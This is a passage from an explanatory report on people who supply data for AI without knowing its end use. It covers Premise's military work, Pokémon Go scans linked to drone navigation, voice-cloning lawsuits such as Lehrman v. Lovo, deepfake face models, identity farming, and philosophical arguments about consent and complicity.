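The San Francisco company Premise Data ran a phone app that paid people for small errands, such as photographing cash machines or reporting the price of food. In June 2021 Byron Tau of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Premise had received at least $5 million for military projects since 2017. Law in Action's *How to Spy on Your Own Country for $1.25 per day* reproduces much of the article. Premise's customers often wanted the observations themselves rather than examples for training a model, but the contributors were just as unaware of who the client was. Tau's documents show that Premise sometimes intended to keep them unaware.

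In 2019 Premise pitched its services to an American special operations task force in Afghanistan. It proposed mapping mosques, banks and internet cafes, and covertly monitoring phone-mast and Wi-Fi signals over 100 square kilometres. According to the presentation, the tasks would need to "safeguard true intent". Another document described "proxy activities", such as counting bus stops, which would give people a reason to walk around while their phones collected data in the background. Contributors on such a task would be mistaken even about what they were supplying, because they would think the client wanted the bus stop count rather than the signal readings.

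The pitch shows what Premise offered, but does not prove that the task force bought it. In its reply, Premise (2021) objected to the word "unwitting". It said it tells contributors upfront that it will pay for their data, own it and market it. It added that market research companies rarely name the final customer because doing so could bias the results. It also said that nobody ever uses its data "to surveil a person or location". That is hard to reconcile with an offer to map mosques for special forces, even if mosques are public places.

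Premise's privacy policy did disclose that the company might have government clients. In Tau's account, only one contributor turned work down. He was in Afghanistan, where a task paid about 25 cents, and the app asked for photographs of Shiite mosques in a part of Kabul that Islamic State had attacked several times. He thought the tasks might involve spying and didn't do them. Like Kauffman, he was alerted by the task itself rather than by anything the company had told him.

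The secrecy can endanger contributors. In 2019 Premise asked people in Ukraine to photograph fields around Odessa and Kyiv, and armed soldiers chased one contributor away from a field beside a military checkpoint, according to a later *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Gig App Gathering Data for US Military, Others Prompts Safety Concerns*. Premise said it deleted the task immediately. IAPP reports that the photographs were for a research project with US Defense Department funding.

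In February 2022, a day after Russia's full-scale invasion, the Ukrainian general staff accused Russia of using Premise for reconnaissance. Butler's *Micro-War* describes screenshots on Twitter that appeared to show tasks paying up to $3.25 to check the locations of ports and medical facilities. Premise denied working for Russia and paused its tasks in Ukraine. It later said that an unnamed law enforcement body had investigated and cleared it of aiding Russian forces. The accusation was probably wrong, but Premise had hidden an American military client from its contributors, which gave Ukrainians reason to doubt its denial.

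### Pokémon Go scans

Players of Pokémon Go, who catch virtual creatures at real places, never thought of themselves as data workers. In 2021, Niantic, the game's developer, began rewarding them for scanning landmarks by filming short videos. Scanning was optional, and Niantic asked separately for permission to keep the footage. According to DroneXL's summary of an investigation by the Dutch newspaper Trouw, players who agreed gave Niantic a licence to pass the footage on to other companies. One player, Floris De Hingh, had scanned the inside of his apartment.

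Trouw reported that the collection held about 30 billion scans. *Pokémon Go players built a 30-billion-photo map that's now training robots* (Gioino, 2026) gives the figure as 30 billion images, which is more likely, since one video scan contains many images. When Niantic sold its games business in 2025, the scans went to a new company, Niantic Spatial. Niantic had used them to build a visual positioning system, which works out where a camera is by comparing its view with a detailed model of the place. Coco Robotics is adopting the system for its delivery robots because GPS is unreliable between tall buildings.

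GPS also fails where an army is jamming it. In December 2025 Niantic Spatial announced a partnership with Vantor, the company Kauffman had traced GeoHIVE to. They plan to combine Niantic Spatial's positioning on the ground with Vantor's in the air, so that a drone and a person below it can share coordinates without a satellite signal (Vantor 2025). Vantor filed the announcement under defence and intelligence. Early tests were accurate to about 1.5 metres, according to The Decoder's *Pokémon Go data helped train AI now linked to military drones*.

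Vantor told Trouw that it would not use data from the game, but declined to say whether the model it planned to deploy had been trained on the scans. Niantic Spatial told Kotaku that sharing the scans was not part of the agreement. It said the scans were "one component" in training its models, and that a model is not a copy of the scans and does not give access to them. Taylor (2026) reports in *Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones* that both companies said Vantor had not received the scans but Niantic had trained its models on them.

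Even if all of this is true, the players' work can still help to guide military drones. Vantor does not need the videos if it can use a model trained on them. Clickworker's contracts leave the same gap.

The denials also leave open how much the scans still matter. Niantic Spatial says the scans trained an "early version" of the model, which now learns increasingly from its business customers' data. But its chief technology officer, Brian McClendon, told Gioino that the company treats player data as "very high-quality ground training data" for improving its use of poorer sources. NL Times' *Scans by Dutch Pokémon Go players may have helped U.S. develop military* (2026) reports that the Delft ethicist Jeroen van den Hoven said in Trouw's investigation that the players had contributed to military applications "indirectly, perhaps minimally but still effectively". He added that nobody can easily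 say which parts of the model came from the game.

There is no public evidence that a drone has used the system in combat, and both companies say the partnership is at an early stage. In February 2026, Vantor also won a contract worth up to $217 million to supply the US Army with 3D terrain for training, but there is no public evidence linking the players' scans to this contract. Niantic Spatial says it no longer receives any data from Pokémon Go, which has a new owner.

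The players had more say than anyone who worked for Appen or Figure Eight, because they had a separate permission screen and could refuse without losing income. But in 2021 nobody could have told them about a deal that was four years away. Even a player who read the whole licence, which said the footage might go to others, would have had no particular reason to think of drones.

### Contributors who might have agreed

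Some people would be glad to help with military work. Will, the former Appen manager, thought that most of the military projects were "useful and helpful", apart from the one that felt like being part of a war. Van den Hoven told Trouw that it is a good thing if visual positioning helps Ukraine to win a just war against an aggressor, but he worries about the technology reaching the wrong hands and about companies misleading players. Haye Kesteloo, who writes for DroneXL, regards navigation without GPS as one of the most important things the drone industry lacks. He still argues that people who consent to a game have not consented to a weapons programme, even if the use turns out to be defensible.

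The Somali case is similar. Some refugees had fled places where the armed group al-Shabaab was active, and might have been pleased to help American forces fight it. Others might have been more concerned about the civilians those forces had killed. Appen apparently did not ask the refugees for their views, and could not have guessed them from their ability to transcribe Somali.

Defence companies may worry that contributors will refuse if they know the purpose, and some surely would. Kauffman, who accepts that some work must be secret, would let people opt out of weapons and surveillance projects when they sign up. It is uncertain how much their refusal would slow a military down. But a company that openly asked Pokémon Go players to film their streets for Ukraine's drones would probably find plenty of volunteers, and they would know what they were helping to build.

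## Faces and voices that can be used for impersonation

A contributor who supplies their face or voice gives a company something that identifies them and that it can copy. Impersonation means producing a voice, face or identity record that passes for a particular real person.

Sometimes the contributor is the person impersonated. Paul Lehrman, a New York voice actor, sold recordings for what the buyer told him was academic research, and later heard a podcast narrated in what sounded like his own voice. In other cases the contributor's data helps a developer build a model that can copy anyone's voice, even if nobody ever copies the contributor's. Microsoft researchers built such a model using recordings of volunteers reading novels aloud for a free audiobook project. A court can compare a cloned voice with the person it imitates, but it is much harder to say what one reader's recordings contributed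 to a fake of a stranger's voice.

### How a speech model learns to copy voices

Older text-to-speech systems usually needed many hours of recordings from one speaker and could speak only in that person's voice. A system that copies new voices must learn how voices differ, so its developers need recordings of many people. VALL-E, which Microsoft researchers presented in January 2023, is a well-documented example.

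The researchers first used a separate program to turn sound into numbers. It cuts a recording into 75 slices a second and describes each slice with eight numbers, each with 1,024 possible values. Three seconds of speech becomes 1,800 numbers.

They then trained a model to predict these numbers one after another from a transcript and the earlier part of the recording. Because the same person speaks throughout, the earlier part holds clues to the rest, such as whether the voice is hoarse, how fast the person talks and whether the room echoes. A model trained on one speaker would not need these clues, because the voice would never change, but a model trained on thousands of speakers makes fewer errors if it uses the opening seconds to predict what kind of voice will follow.

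To copy a new voice, a user supplies a three-second sample, its transcript and a new sentence. The model continues the sample as if it were the beginning of a longer recording, so the new sentence comes out in the sampled voice. No further training is necessary. Loevy & Loevy, a law firm suing Microsoft, quotes the researchers in its *Microsoft BIPA Complaint* (2026) as saying that the copy also preserves the speaker's emotion and the acoustics of the sample.

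*Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* had already shown in 2018 that training on more speakers can improve voice cloning. Jia and colleagues at Google first trained a network to tell whether two recordings came from the same person, as a bank's voice check does. The network turned a few seconds of speech into a list of numbers, which a speech generator used to imitate the voice. When they trained the first network on 18,000 speakers instead of about 1,200, listeners rated the imitations of people not in the training data as closer to the originals. Somebody who records phrases to help a bank recognise its customers may therefore be supplying data that could also be used to build a voice cloner.

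### From LibriVox to a three-second sample

Since 2005, volunteers for the LibriVox project have recorded books that are out of copyright. They put their recordings in the public domain, so anyone may use them for any purpose, including selling them. The recordings are also very good training data because each one is long, has a single speaker and comes with a known text.

Google researchers used LibriVox recordings to make LibriTTS (2019), a dataset for training text-to-speech systems, with 585 hours of speech from 2,456 readers. Facebook researchers made the much larger Libri-Light (2020) for research on speech recognition. Microsoft then used Libri-Light, without any payment, to train VALL-E, which imitates speech. Loevy & Loevy quote Microsoft's figures for Libri-Light of 60,000 hours and more than 7,000 speakers, or about eight and a half hours per speaker.

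The law firm objects that Microsoft did not get each speaker's consent. This objection is weaker for LibriVox than for most audio, because LibriVox's readers had allowed every use in advance. But many of them did so when using a recording meant listening to it or perhaps selling it on a CD. Even a reader who studied the terms carefully in 2008 would have had little reason to think of voice cloning.

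There is no evidence that anyone has used VALL-E for fraud. Microsoft kept the model's successor, VALL-E 2, as a research project and said it had no plans to put it into a product. Other developers published models trained on recordings of the same readers. YourTTS, an open system from 2021, was trained partly on LibriTTS and could adapt to a new voice with less than a minute of speech.

### What newer systems need

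Copying a voice from a three-second sample was a striking research result in 2023 and is now an ordinary feature. Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS, which the company released for anyone to download in January 2026, can do this. Microsoft sells Personal Voice, which works from short samples in more than 90 languages.

The voice sample needed to imitate someone has hardly shrunk since VALL-E, perhaps because it was already so short, but the training data has grown. Microsoft trained NaturalSpeech 3 (2024) on about 200,000 hours of speech. Qwen3-TTS was trained on more than five million hours, over 80 times as much as VALL-E.

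Longer recordings still help in making a very close copy of a voice. ElevenLabs, a large seller of cloned voices, asks for a minute or two of audio for a quick clone and at least half an hour for its most accurate one. But a voicemail greeting may now be long enough for a recognisable copy, so refusing to sell recordings of your voice gives little protection if a recording is already online.

### How image models copy faces

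Developers train image generators on vast numbers of captioned pictures, from which the models learn what faces look like in general. Someone else can then adjust a model slightly, using a few pictures of a particular person, so that it draws that person in any scene.

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt found almost 35,000 of these adjusted models available to download from two popular model-sharing sites, Civitai and Hugging Face. The models were made to depict identifiable people, and users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Making one took as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a good home computer. About 96 per cent of the models depicted women, and many showed signs of being intended for making sexual images without consent. The women ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer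 than 10,000 followers.

A download does not prove that anyone made or shared a harmful picture, and the count does not include models that people share privately. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, after the researchers had collected their data. In July, 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face.

Most of the women had not knowingly contributed anything to AI. Their pictures were on social media, and the general models were trained mainly on images copied from the web. Paid selfies matter more to tools that need only one photograph of a person. InstantID, published in 2024, uses a face-recognition network to turn a photo into a list of numbers, which it gives to an image generator. A face-recognition network trained on paid selfies should describe faces more reliably, both for this purpose and for identity checks.

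Nothing connects Clickworker's order of selfies with a tool of this kind, but its contributors had no way to rule it out.

### Lehrman v. Lovo

The best-documented case of a contributor whose voice became a product involves Lovo, a company that sells computer-generated narration. The case began on Fiverr, a website where freelancers sell small jobs. *Opinion and Order* (Oetken, 2025), written by a federal judge in New York, tells the story as the voice actors allege it, because a court at that stage has to assume that their allegations are true.

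In October 2019 a user called "tomlsg" approached the actor Linnea Sage. When Sage asked what the recordings were for, the user replied that they were test scripts for radio advertisements, for internal use only. Sage asked for confirmation that nobody would broadcast them, received the same answer, and earned $400. The actors allege that "tomlsg" was Tom Lee, one of Lovo's founders.

In May 2020 an anonymous user, whom Lovo's lawyers later identified as an employee, offered Lehrman work for "research purposes only". Lehrman asked for a guarantee that the scripts would serve no other purpose, and then asked whether anyone would rearrange them. The user reassured him on both points, and he delivered the recordings for $1,200.

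Three years later, in July 2023, the two actors heard an episode of *Deadline Strike Talk*, a podcast about the Hollywood strikes, whose narrator sounded identical to Lehrman. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had helped to produce it, confirmed that the voice came from a paid Lovo subscription. Lovo was selling the voice as "Kyle Snow", and the actors allege that it was the software's default. They also found a copy of Sage's voice under the name "Sally Coleman". Lovo had played Sage's real recording beside the clone in a 2020 pitch to investors.

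When the actors' lawyers complained, Lovo acknowledged that it had made the two characters from the Fiverr recordings. It said it had permission, sales were negligible and it had removed the voices. The actors dispute that it removed them. They sued in May 2024, seeking at least $5 million for themselves and other voice actors, according to Claims Journal (2024).

Lovo asked the court to dismiss the whole case. On 10 July 2025 the judge dismissed most of the federal claims and let the main state-law claims continue.

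| Claim | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Continues | The Fiverr messages could form a written contract |
| New York Civil Rights Law, on commercial use of a person's voice | Continues | "Voice" can include a digital copy |
| New York consumer protection law | Continues | Lovo promised customers commercial rights that it may not have had |
| Copyright, for playing Sage's own recording in marketing | Continues | Lovo had not bought the right to promote its product with it |
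| Copyright, for training on the recordings | Dismissed, but the actors could amend it | The complaint never explained what training involves |
| Copyright, for the cloned speech | Dismissed | Copyright protects a recording, and a new recording may imitate it |
| Federal trademark and false advertising law | Dismissed | The actors' voices were the product and did not work as a brand; false claims about licences fall outside the law |
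| Fraud | Dismissed | The claim repeated the contract claim and showed no loss that New York compensates as fraud |

The contract claim survived because both actors had asked how their recordings would be used. Fiverr's standard terms let the buyer of a voice recording use it forever for almost anything except advertising and broadcasting, and Lovo argued that this included training its software. Oetken found it plausible that the promises in the messages had replaced the standard terms. An actor who delivered the same recordings without asking would have had a much weaker case. On most crowdwork platforms, workers have no client they can ask.

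Lovo also argued that the promises were unenforceable because New York requires a signed document for agreements that cannot be completed within a year. The judge agreed that the requirement applied, since the promises had no end date, but held that messages sent under screen names could satisfy it.

The Civil Rights Law claim required more interpretation. The law forbids using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that the living had no protection against digital copies, because in 2021 the state had added a section on digital copies of dead people. The judge replied that New York courts had already applied the law to computer-generated images of living people, so the state had no need to add a section for them. He also rejected, for the time being, the argument that the actors had missed the one-year deadline, because Lovo's software kept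 producing new speech in their voices. Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami, lawyers at the firm Skadden, predict in *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* that the decision will be an important precedent wherever a model replicates part of a person's identity.

No court has decided whether the actors' account is true, and perhaps none will. Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a company closes and a trustee sells what it owns. The judge paused the case on 28 May 2026, shortly before a hearing on a further motion to dismiss. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). That is about a twentieth of what the actors had sought for the class, so even a complete victory might now bring them very little.

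### What publicity rights protect

The right of publicity is the right to control commercial use of one's identity. The United States has no general federal version, so protection depends on the state. In 1988 a federal appeals court applying California law allowed the singer Bette Midler to sue Ford over a commercial that used an imitator. Midler was famous, but New York's statute covers anyone whose voice is recognisable, so two actors whom most listeners could not name were able to use it.

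A 2024 Tennessee law goes further and can make companies liable for distributing tools whose main purpose is to copy people's voices or likenesses without permission. But most publicity claims depend on somebody recognising the person. They offer little to a LibriVox reader whose recordings helped teach a model how voices differ, because nobody can recognise that reader in a clone of someone else. Federal copyright law won't help against such clones either if courts follow the Lovo ruling on imitation, but whether developers may train on a recording without permission is still unsettled.

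### Actors who sold their faces

Several companies rent out avatars, which are video copies of real people that speak any script a customer types. In AFP's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms -- and regretted it* (2025), actors describe spending half a day in front of a green screen, showing different emotions and reading from a teleprompter. Customers pick a face, a language and a tone. Basic versions can be free, and professional ones cost a few hundred euros. Actors receive up to a few thousand euros.

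In October 2024, Adam Coy, a 29-year-old actor and director in New York, licensed his face and voice to a company called MCM for a year for $1,000. The contract ruled out pornography, alcohol and tobacco. A few months later, his partner's mother came across videos in which his digital double claimed to come from the future and predicted disasters. The contract allowed this. Coy had expected something more like a cartoon and found the videos surreal, but he called the deal "decent money for little work".

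Simon Lee, a South Korean actor, saw his avatar appear on TikTok and Instagram as a surgeon or a gynaecologist, recommending lemon balm tea for weight loss and ice baths for acne. Lee told AFP that a decent advertisement would not have bothered him, but these were scams. His contract prevented him from having them removed.

Connor Yeates, a British actor and model, was sleeping on a friend's sofa when he signed a three-year contract with the London company Synthesia for 4,600 euros. Someone used his avatar to promote Ibrahim Traoré, who took power in Burkina Faso in a 2022 coup. Alexandru Voica, Synthesia's head of corporate affairs, said that "a few videos slipped our content moderation", partly because the company had not properly enforced its rules on propaganda and exaggerated claims. Synthesia says it has since introduced new procedures. Some competitors are less strict, and an AFP journalist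 got an avatar from another platform to say outrageous things.

These actors knew more than most contributors, including the company, the technology, and the fact that strangers would write the scripts. They could not know what the scripts would say, because the customers had not written them yet. A contract can list forbidden subjects, but Coy's listed only three, and an actor would find it hard to anticipate that his double might foretell disasters. A right to reject individual scripts, or to withdraw after a bad one, would have helped all three men more than a longer list.

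Signing also weakened their legal position. New York's law applies only where the person has not given written consent, and Coy had given it. Lehrman, with a few chat messages and no formal contract, had the stronger claim. Alyssa Malchiodi, a business lawyer who has advised people in this situation, told AFP that clients had not fully understood what they were agreeing to. She warns against broad, perpetual and irrevocable terms.

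The misled viewers are victims too, because someone who takes Lee for a surgeon may follow the advice. A labelled cartoon would probably have been less convincing. Synthesia's Voica says that real people are still better than purely generated characters at facial movement and body language, which is why the companies pay actors.

### Lawsuits over voices in training data

In May 2026 seven Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators sued nine companies over their systems' general ability to produce voices. Loevy & Loevy's *Illinois Journalists, Actors, and Vocal Artists File Class-Action Lawsuits* lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, ElevenLabs, Adobe and Samsung. One plaintiff, Lindsey Dorcus, has narrated more than 200 audiobooks. Unlike Lehrman, the plaintiffs sold nothing to the companies. They allege that the companies extracted voiceprints, which are numerical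 descriptions of a voice that can identify the speaker, from their published recordings without the written consent that Illinois law requires. They also claim violations of the state's right of publicity.

Voice actors suing tech companies over AI training have difficulty showing that their recordings were used. According to MediaPost's *Voice Actors Sue Tech Companies Over AI Training*, they mostly allege this on "information and belief", a legal phrase for a belief held without direct proof, because the companies have not published their sources. In their claim against Microsoft, they argue that their long, clean, single-speaker recordings resemble the audiobooks used to train VALL-E. This makes their recordings suitable for training, but many other recordings are too, so the resemblance does not prove that Microsoft used theirs.

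Google and Meta asked at the end of July for the voice actors' lawsuits against them to be dismissed, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026) reports that in August the cases were before seven different judges, and that Apple wanted a single judge to hear them. Apple's lawyers said that the plaintiffs "allege only that their recordings are available on the internet". If the judges accept this argument, companies that keep their training sources secret will be safer from such suits than companies that publish them. Microsoft's researchers named Libri-Light as a training source in the VALL-E paper, and that disclosure is now evidence against their employer.

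Customers who want to clone a voice with Microsoft's products must have the speaker record a statement of agreement, and Microsoft's software checks that the statement and the sample come from the same person. In the complaint against Microsoft, Loevy & Loevy argue that the company built nothing similar for the people whose recordings it used to train its models to speak. Microsoft's rule addresses the risk that a customer will impersonate a particular person, but it does nothing for someone whose voice is one of thousands in the training data.

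A narrower case has made more progress. David Greene, a former presenter on the American network NPR, says that a male voice in Google's NotebookLM, a research tool that turns documents into podcast-style conversations, imitates his. Google says it used a paid professional actor. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that a California judge rejected Google's attempt to end the case at the outset. Greene can play the two voices side by side, which the Illinois plaintiffs cannot do. If Google's account is right, Greene is claiming a voice that the actor sold to the company.

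### Identity documents with matching selfies

Some buyers want the contributor's identity. In December 2024 iProov, a British company that sells face-verification technology, reported that a criminal group had collected genuine identity documents and matching images of their owners' faces. iProov believed many of the owners had willingly supplied both for payment. The group operated in Latin America, and iProov had seen similar activity in Eastern Europe. The practice is known as identity farming.

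A genuine document with its owner's real face is valuable to fraudsters because it contains no forgery to detect. The owners risk having accounts or debts in their names, and deceived banks lose money too. iProov did not say how many identities the group held, and it has a commercial interest in the threat. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the size of the market.

Legitimate data companies ask for almost the same things as fraudsters. Examples include the document project that Dias found and Defined.ai's paired selfies and identity cards, though nothing suggests that either supplied criminals. A person in Brazil who receives such an offer through a messaging group cannot easily tell a data company from a fraudster, since both withhold the client's name and quickly pay a small sum. When platforms treat anonymous requests for passports as normal, they make fraudsters' offers look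 normal too.

Criminals can also steal a legitimate collection and use it for impersonation. People can easily change a stolen password and, with some trouble, replace a passport, but they keep the same face. Contributors of this kind of data therefore need to know how long the buyer will keep the files as well as what the buyer will do with them.

### Data for detecting fakes

Much of this material is collected to prevent impersonation. The Toloka task that asked for a selfie beside a printed photo of the same face would suit a system that detects when someone holds a picture up to a camera. The workers in Argentina who photographed and altered their relatives' documents were helping to train a forgery detector.

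The same examples can help someone produce fakes. A detector learns from genuine and false items which details give the false ones away, and a forger could use the same information. A developer can also test fakes against the detector and keep those that pass. Since 2014, developers of image generators have done roughly this by training two networks against each other, one to produce pictures and the other to detect them.

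LibriVox readers' voices have been used both to make fake speech and to improve its detection. ASVspoof is a series of public competitions to detect fake speech. For its fifth edition, in 2024, the organisers used a dataset of LibriVox recordings to build a collection with about 2,000 speakers. Participants supplied fake speech from 32 systems, some of it designed to fool detectors. Including such speech makes the competition a better test, since real fraudsters will also adapt, and it leaves researchers with a large public collection of convincing fakes.

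There is still a strong case for collecting such data, because banks and phone companies need detectors, and detectors trained only on last year's fakes do badly on new ones. But contributors learn less from the phrase "fraud prevention" than they might think. They would learn more if the platform said whether the buyer may also use the data to train a system that generates faces, voices or documents. Clients can usually answer that when they place the order.

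## Consent and responsibility when the use is unknown

Almost everyone in the cases so far agreed to something. Ismail agreed to transcribe recordings, and Pokémon Go players pressed a button that let Niantic keep their videos. Critics of blind collection think this agreement does little to justify what followed. Their argument has four steps:

1. A person's consent is valid only if they know the facts that matter to their decision.
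2. The end use of the data matters to many contributors.
3. Blind collection hides the end use.
4. Many contributors have therefore not validly consented to the use of their data.

The third step is true by definition, so the argument depends on the first two. The question here is moral, and the law has its own tests of valid consent.

### How much a person must know

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, start from medical ethics, where consent is valid only if the patient is capable of deciding, has adequate information and chooses freely. Market transactions usually require much less. Someone who sells a used car doesn't need to know where the buyer will drive it, and workers in a screw factory don't know which machines the screws will go into. If valid consent required full knowledge, hardly any sale would meet the standard.

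A narrower version of the first step is more plausible. The philosopher Tom Dougherty argued in *Sex, Lies, and Consent* (2013) that consent is invalid if it was obtained by deceiving someone about a deal-breaker, a fact that would have made them refuse. His argument was about sex, but it also applies to data contributors. The voice actors in the Lovo case allege that they asked about the one thing they cared about and got a false answer.

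Most blind collection involves withholding information, not lying. A contributor who sees the name "Spoofy Doo" and no client knows that something is missing. Uploading a video anyway is a gamble, and people can validly consent to gambles, such as buying a lottery ticket. But a lottery player knows they can lose only the price of the ticket, and the seller doesn't know the winning number. Contributors rarely know the worst outcome, and the client often already knows the end use. Contributors' consent is weakest when the client withholds a fact it could easily share, and stronger when nobody has decided on a use and the company admits this.

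Pistilli and Trevelin go further and argue that people cannot meaningfully consent to what generative AI will produce from their data, because nobody can foresee it. An actor who records audiobooks cannot evaluate every speech that a clone of their voice might give. This argument seems too broad, since novelists can't foresee what readers will do with their books either. An actor can agree to narration only and hold the company to that limit. Pistilli and Trevelin's point about time is harder to answer. A patient can stop a treatment, but a contributor usually cannot take their data back out of a trained model, so they cannot undo a decision they made without knowing how the data would be used.

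The comparison with screws works better for annotation than for selfies, because a box around a pedestrian is not about the person who drew it. However, *Beyond Fair Pay* (2021) warns that labels can reveal things about the annotator, particularly when the task asks for opinions, and that the time someone takes over a task may do so too. Unlike most annotators, the factory worker also knows which company employs them and can find out what it sells.

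### Whether contributors care

Some contributors clearly care about the end use. Krystal Kauffman gave up paid work over it, and Santosh was alarmed to learn what NTechLab did. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), based on a survey of 207 American crowdworkers, advises researchers who ask sensitive questions to explain their purpose and how they will use the data. The respondents were the first 207 people to see the survey, so the sample may over-represent those who are on MTurk most often.

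Contributors lose pay if they refuse a task, but not if they only want an explanation. The surveys and interviews do not show how many people would turn down a military or police project at the usual pay. Several of Bengaluru's market vendors wore the cameras even though they knew that robots might replace them.

The argument still holds if only a minority would refuse, but its conclusion applies to fewer people. If one in ten of Appen's Somali transcribers would have turned down military work, their consent would have been defective, and Appen could not have identified them without asking.

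### What makes broad consent acceptable

Medical researchers have long asked people for broad consent, meaning agreement to a class of future uses that nobody has specified. About 500,000 volunteers joined UK Biobank, a store of health data and biological samples, between 2006 and 2010. They agreed to health-related research in the public interest, but could not have known which studies would follow. If broad consent is valid, not knowing the end use does not by itself invalidate a contributor's consent.

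Broad consent to a biobank is reasonable because volunteers delegate the decision about each study to people who will know more when it is proposed. Researchers must describe their project and sign a contract, the biobank can turn them down, and volunteers can withdraw. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025), based on interviews with 12 people including data workers and activists, describes participation as a ladder in which people must be informed before they can consent, and must consent before they can have agency, meaning the power to shape the outcome. The biobank example suggests that the order is less strict, because a volunteer who knows nothing about next year's studies but can leave has more control than someone who is told "this is for AI" and signs an irrevocable licence.

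A data market has no equivalent of the biobank's reviewers. Clickworker can turn down an order, but it earns money from each one it accepts. In the United States, ethics boards must review most federally funded research on human subjects, while a company that buys selfies with its own money usually needs no such approval. Extending this review to data companies would not be enough, because under federal rules the boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, and the end use of data is roughly that kind of effect.

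### When review failed

The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study has followed more than 11,000 American children since 2015, with brain scans, tests and DNA samples. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) holds the data, decides who may use it, and discourages research that could promote negative stereotypes.

*Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for 'Race Science'* (McIntire, 2026) reports how a small group got around these controls. In 2018 Bryan Pesta, a management professor at Cleveland State University, applied for data on about 9,500 children from a similar study in Philadelphia. He said he was comparing brain size and cognitive ability in men and women. Emails from a later lawsuit show that a collaborator had called this topic "a sneaky way" to get data for work on race and intelligence. In 2019 Pesta and three others published a paper that attributed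 higher intelligence to European ancestry. The NIH ordered him to stop and began an investigation, but about a year later, while the investigation was still open, it approved his request for the ABCD data. Pesta denies misleading the agency.

McIntire counts at least 16 papers by the group. The ABCD Study's scientists reply in *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth* that Pesta himself published nothing based on ABCD data. They agree that he gave the NIH misleading information and passed the data without permission to someone who then posted material based on it.

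Several families told McIntire that they would never have joined if they had known that anyone could use the data to promote racial division. They spoke with hindsight, but this is unusually direct evidence that end use matters to people who gave data willingly. The organisers had known about the misuse and had not told the families. The ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents* explains that the organisers wanted to spare families distress and avoid giving the claims a platform. But families who did not know about the misuse could not withdraw because of it.

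Broad consent also depends on rules that can change after people have given it. Early in 2025 the NIH revised its guidelines for a large genetic database and removed skin colour, ancestry and ethnicity from its description of stigmatising research. Enforcement is also inconsistent. McIntire found at least 63 cases since 2007 in which the NIH or approved researchers had released genetic data improperly, misused it or left it open to theft. That is fewer than one case per thousand approved requests, but a federal watchdog warned in 2025 that the NIH lacked the resources to monitor downloads properly and might be missing violations.

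In April 2026, UK Biobank found its data for sale on a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. It told volunteers in *A message to our participants* that it had supplied the data, without names, to researchers at three academic institutions. Alibaba removed the listings, apparently before anyone bought the data, and UK Biobank suspended the three institutions. It also paused access for everyone else, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026). By November it planned to reopen in stages, with stricter checks on researchers and more active monitoring, the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported in *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes from the incident that biobanks must keep supervising data after approving a researcher.

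These failures don't refute the case for broad consent, because in both cases somebody broke a rule, and an institution could then cut off access. But if a data company had bought the children's scans under a transferable licence, Pesta's group could have paid for a copy without breaking any rule.

Reuse can strain broad consent even without misconduct. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose AI systems that developers train on huge collections of brain recordings. The developer hides a short stretch of a recording, the model predicts it from the rest, and after many repetitions somebody can adapt the model to detect Alzheimer's disease or decode intended speech. The data includes recordings that hospitals and researchers collected decades ago, sometimes combined with data from commercial devices. A committee can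 approve training such a model but cannot assess its eventual uses, because nobody has chosen them yet. Volunteers then have no better protection than contributors to a data market, unless the committee also keeps a say over how people use the model.

### Whether an unknowing contributor shares the blame

Joan Kinyua told the Bureau that some workers blame themselves when they learn too late what a project was for. Whether they are right to do so depends partly on whether they could have known.

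In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discussed a doctor who harms a baby with an outdated treatment after failing to read about its dangers. If the doctor is to blame, it is for that earlier failure. By this standard, most contributors are innocent. Ismail wanted to know what his recordings were for but had nobody to ask who knew. Kauffman had no reason to ask until the instructions mentioned "border crossings", and then she stopped and investigated. If she had carried on and avoided finding out, she would have been choosing to stay ignorant.

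The duty to ask how data will be used is stronger when there are warning signs, when the possible harm is serious, and when asking is easy and likely to work. A contributor earning 25 cents for a task may spend longer asking than doing the task, and may achieve nothing. A platform can ask the client in one email before it accepts the order. Not knowing the use can therefore excuse the contributor without excusing the platform.

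The philosopher Christopher Kutz reaches a similar result with a different argument in *Complicity* (2000). He holds people accountable for a harm when they intentionally take part in the joint action that causes it. His example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, where a single crew made hardly any difference to the destruction but every crew knew what the raid was for. Toloka's contributors thought they were labelling video and did not intend to take part in policing Moscow, so on Kutz's account they are not complicit. An engineer at NTechLab who knew who the customer was may be complicit, however small the engineer's part.

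A contributor who does find out how the data will be used, and carries on, might point out that their part is tiny. Each contributor to Clickworker's selfie order, for example, supplied less than a thousandth of the photographs. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit replies to this excuse by imagining a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together, they leave the victims in agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

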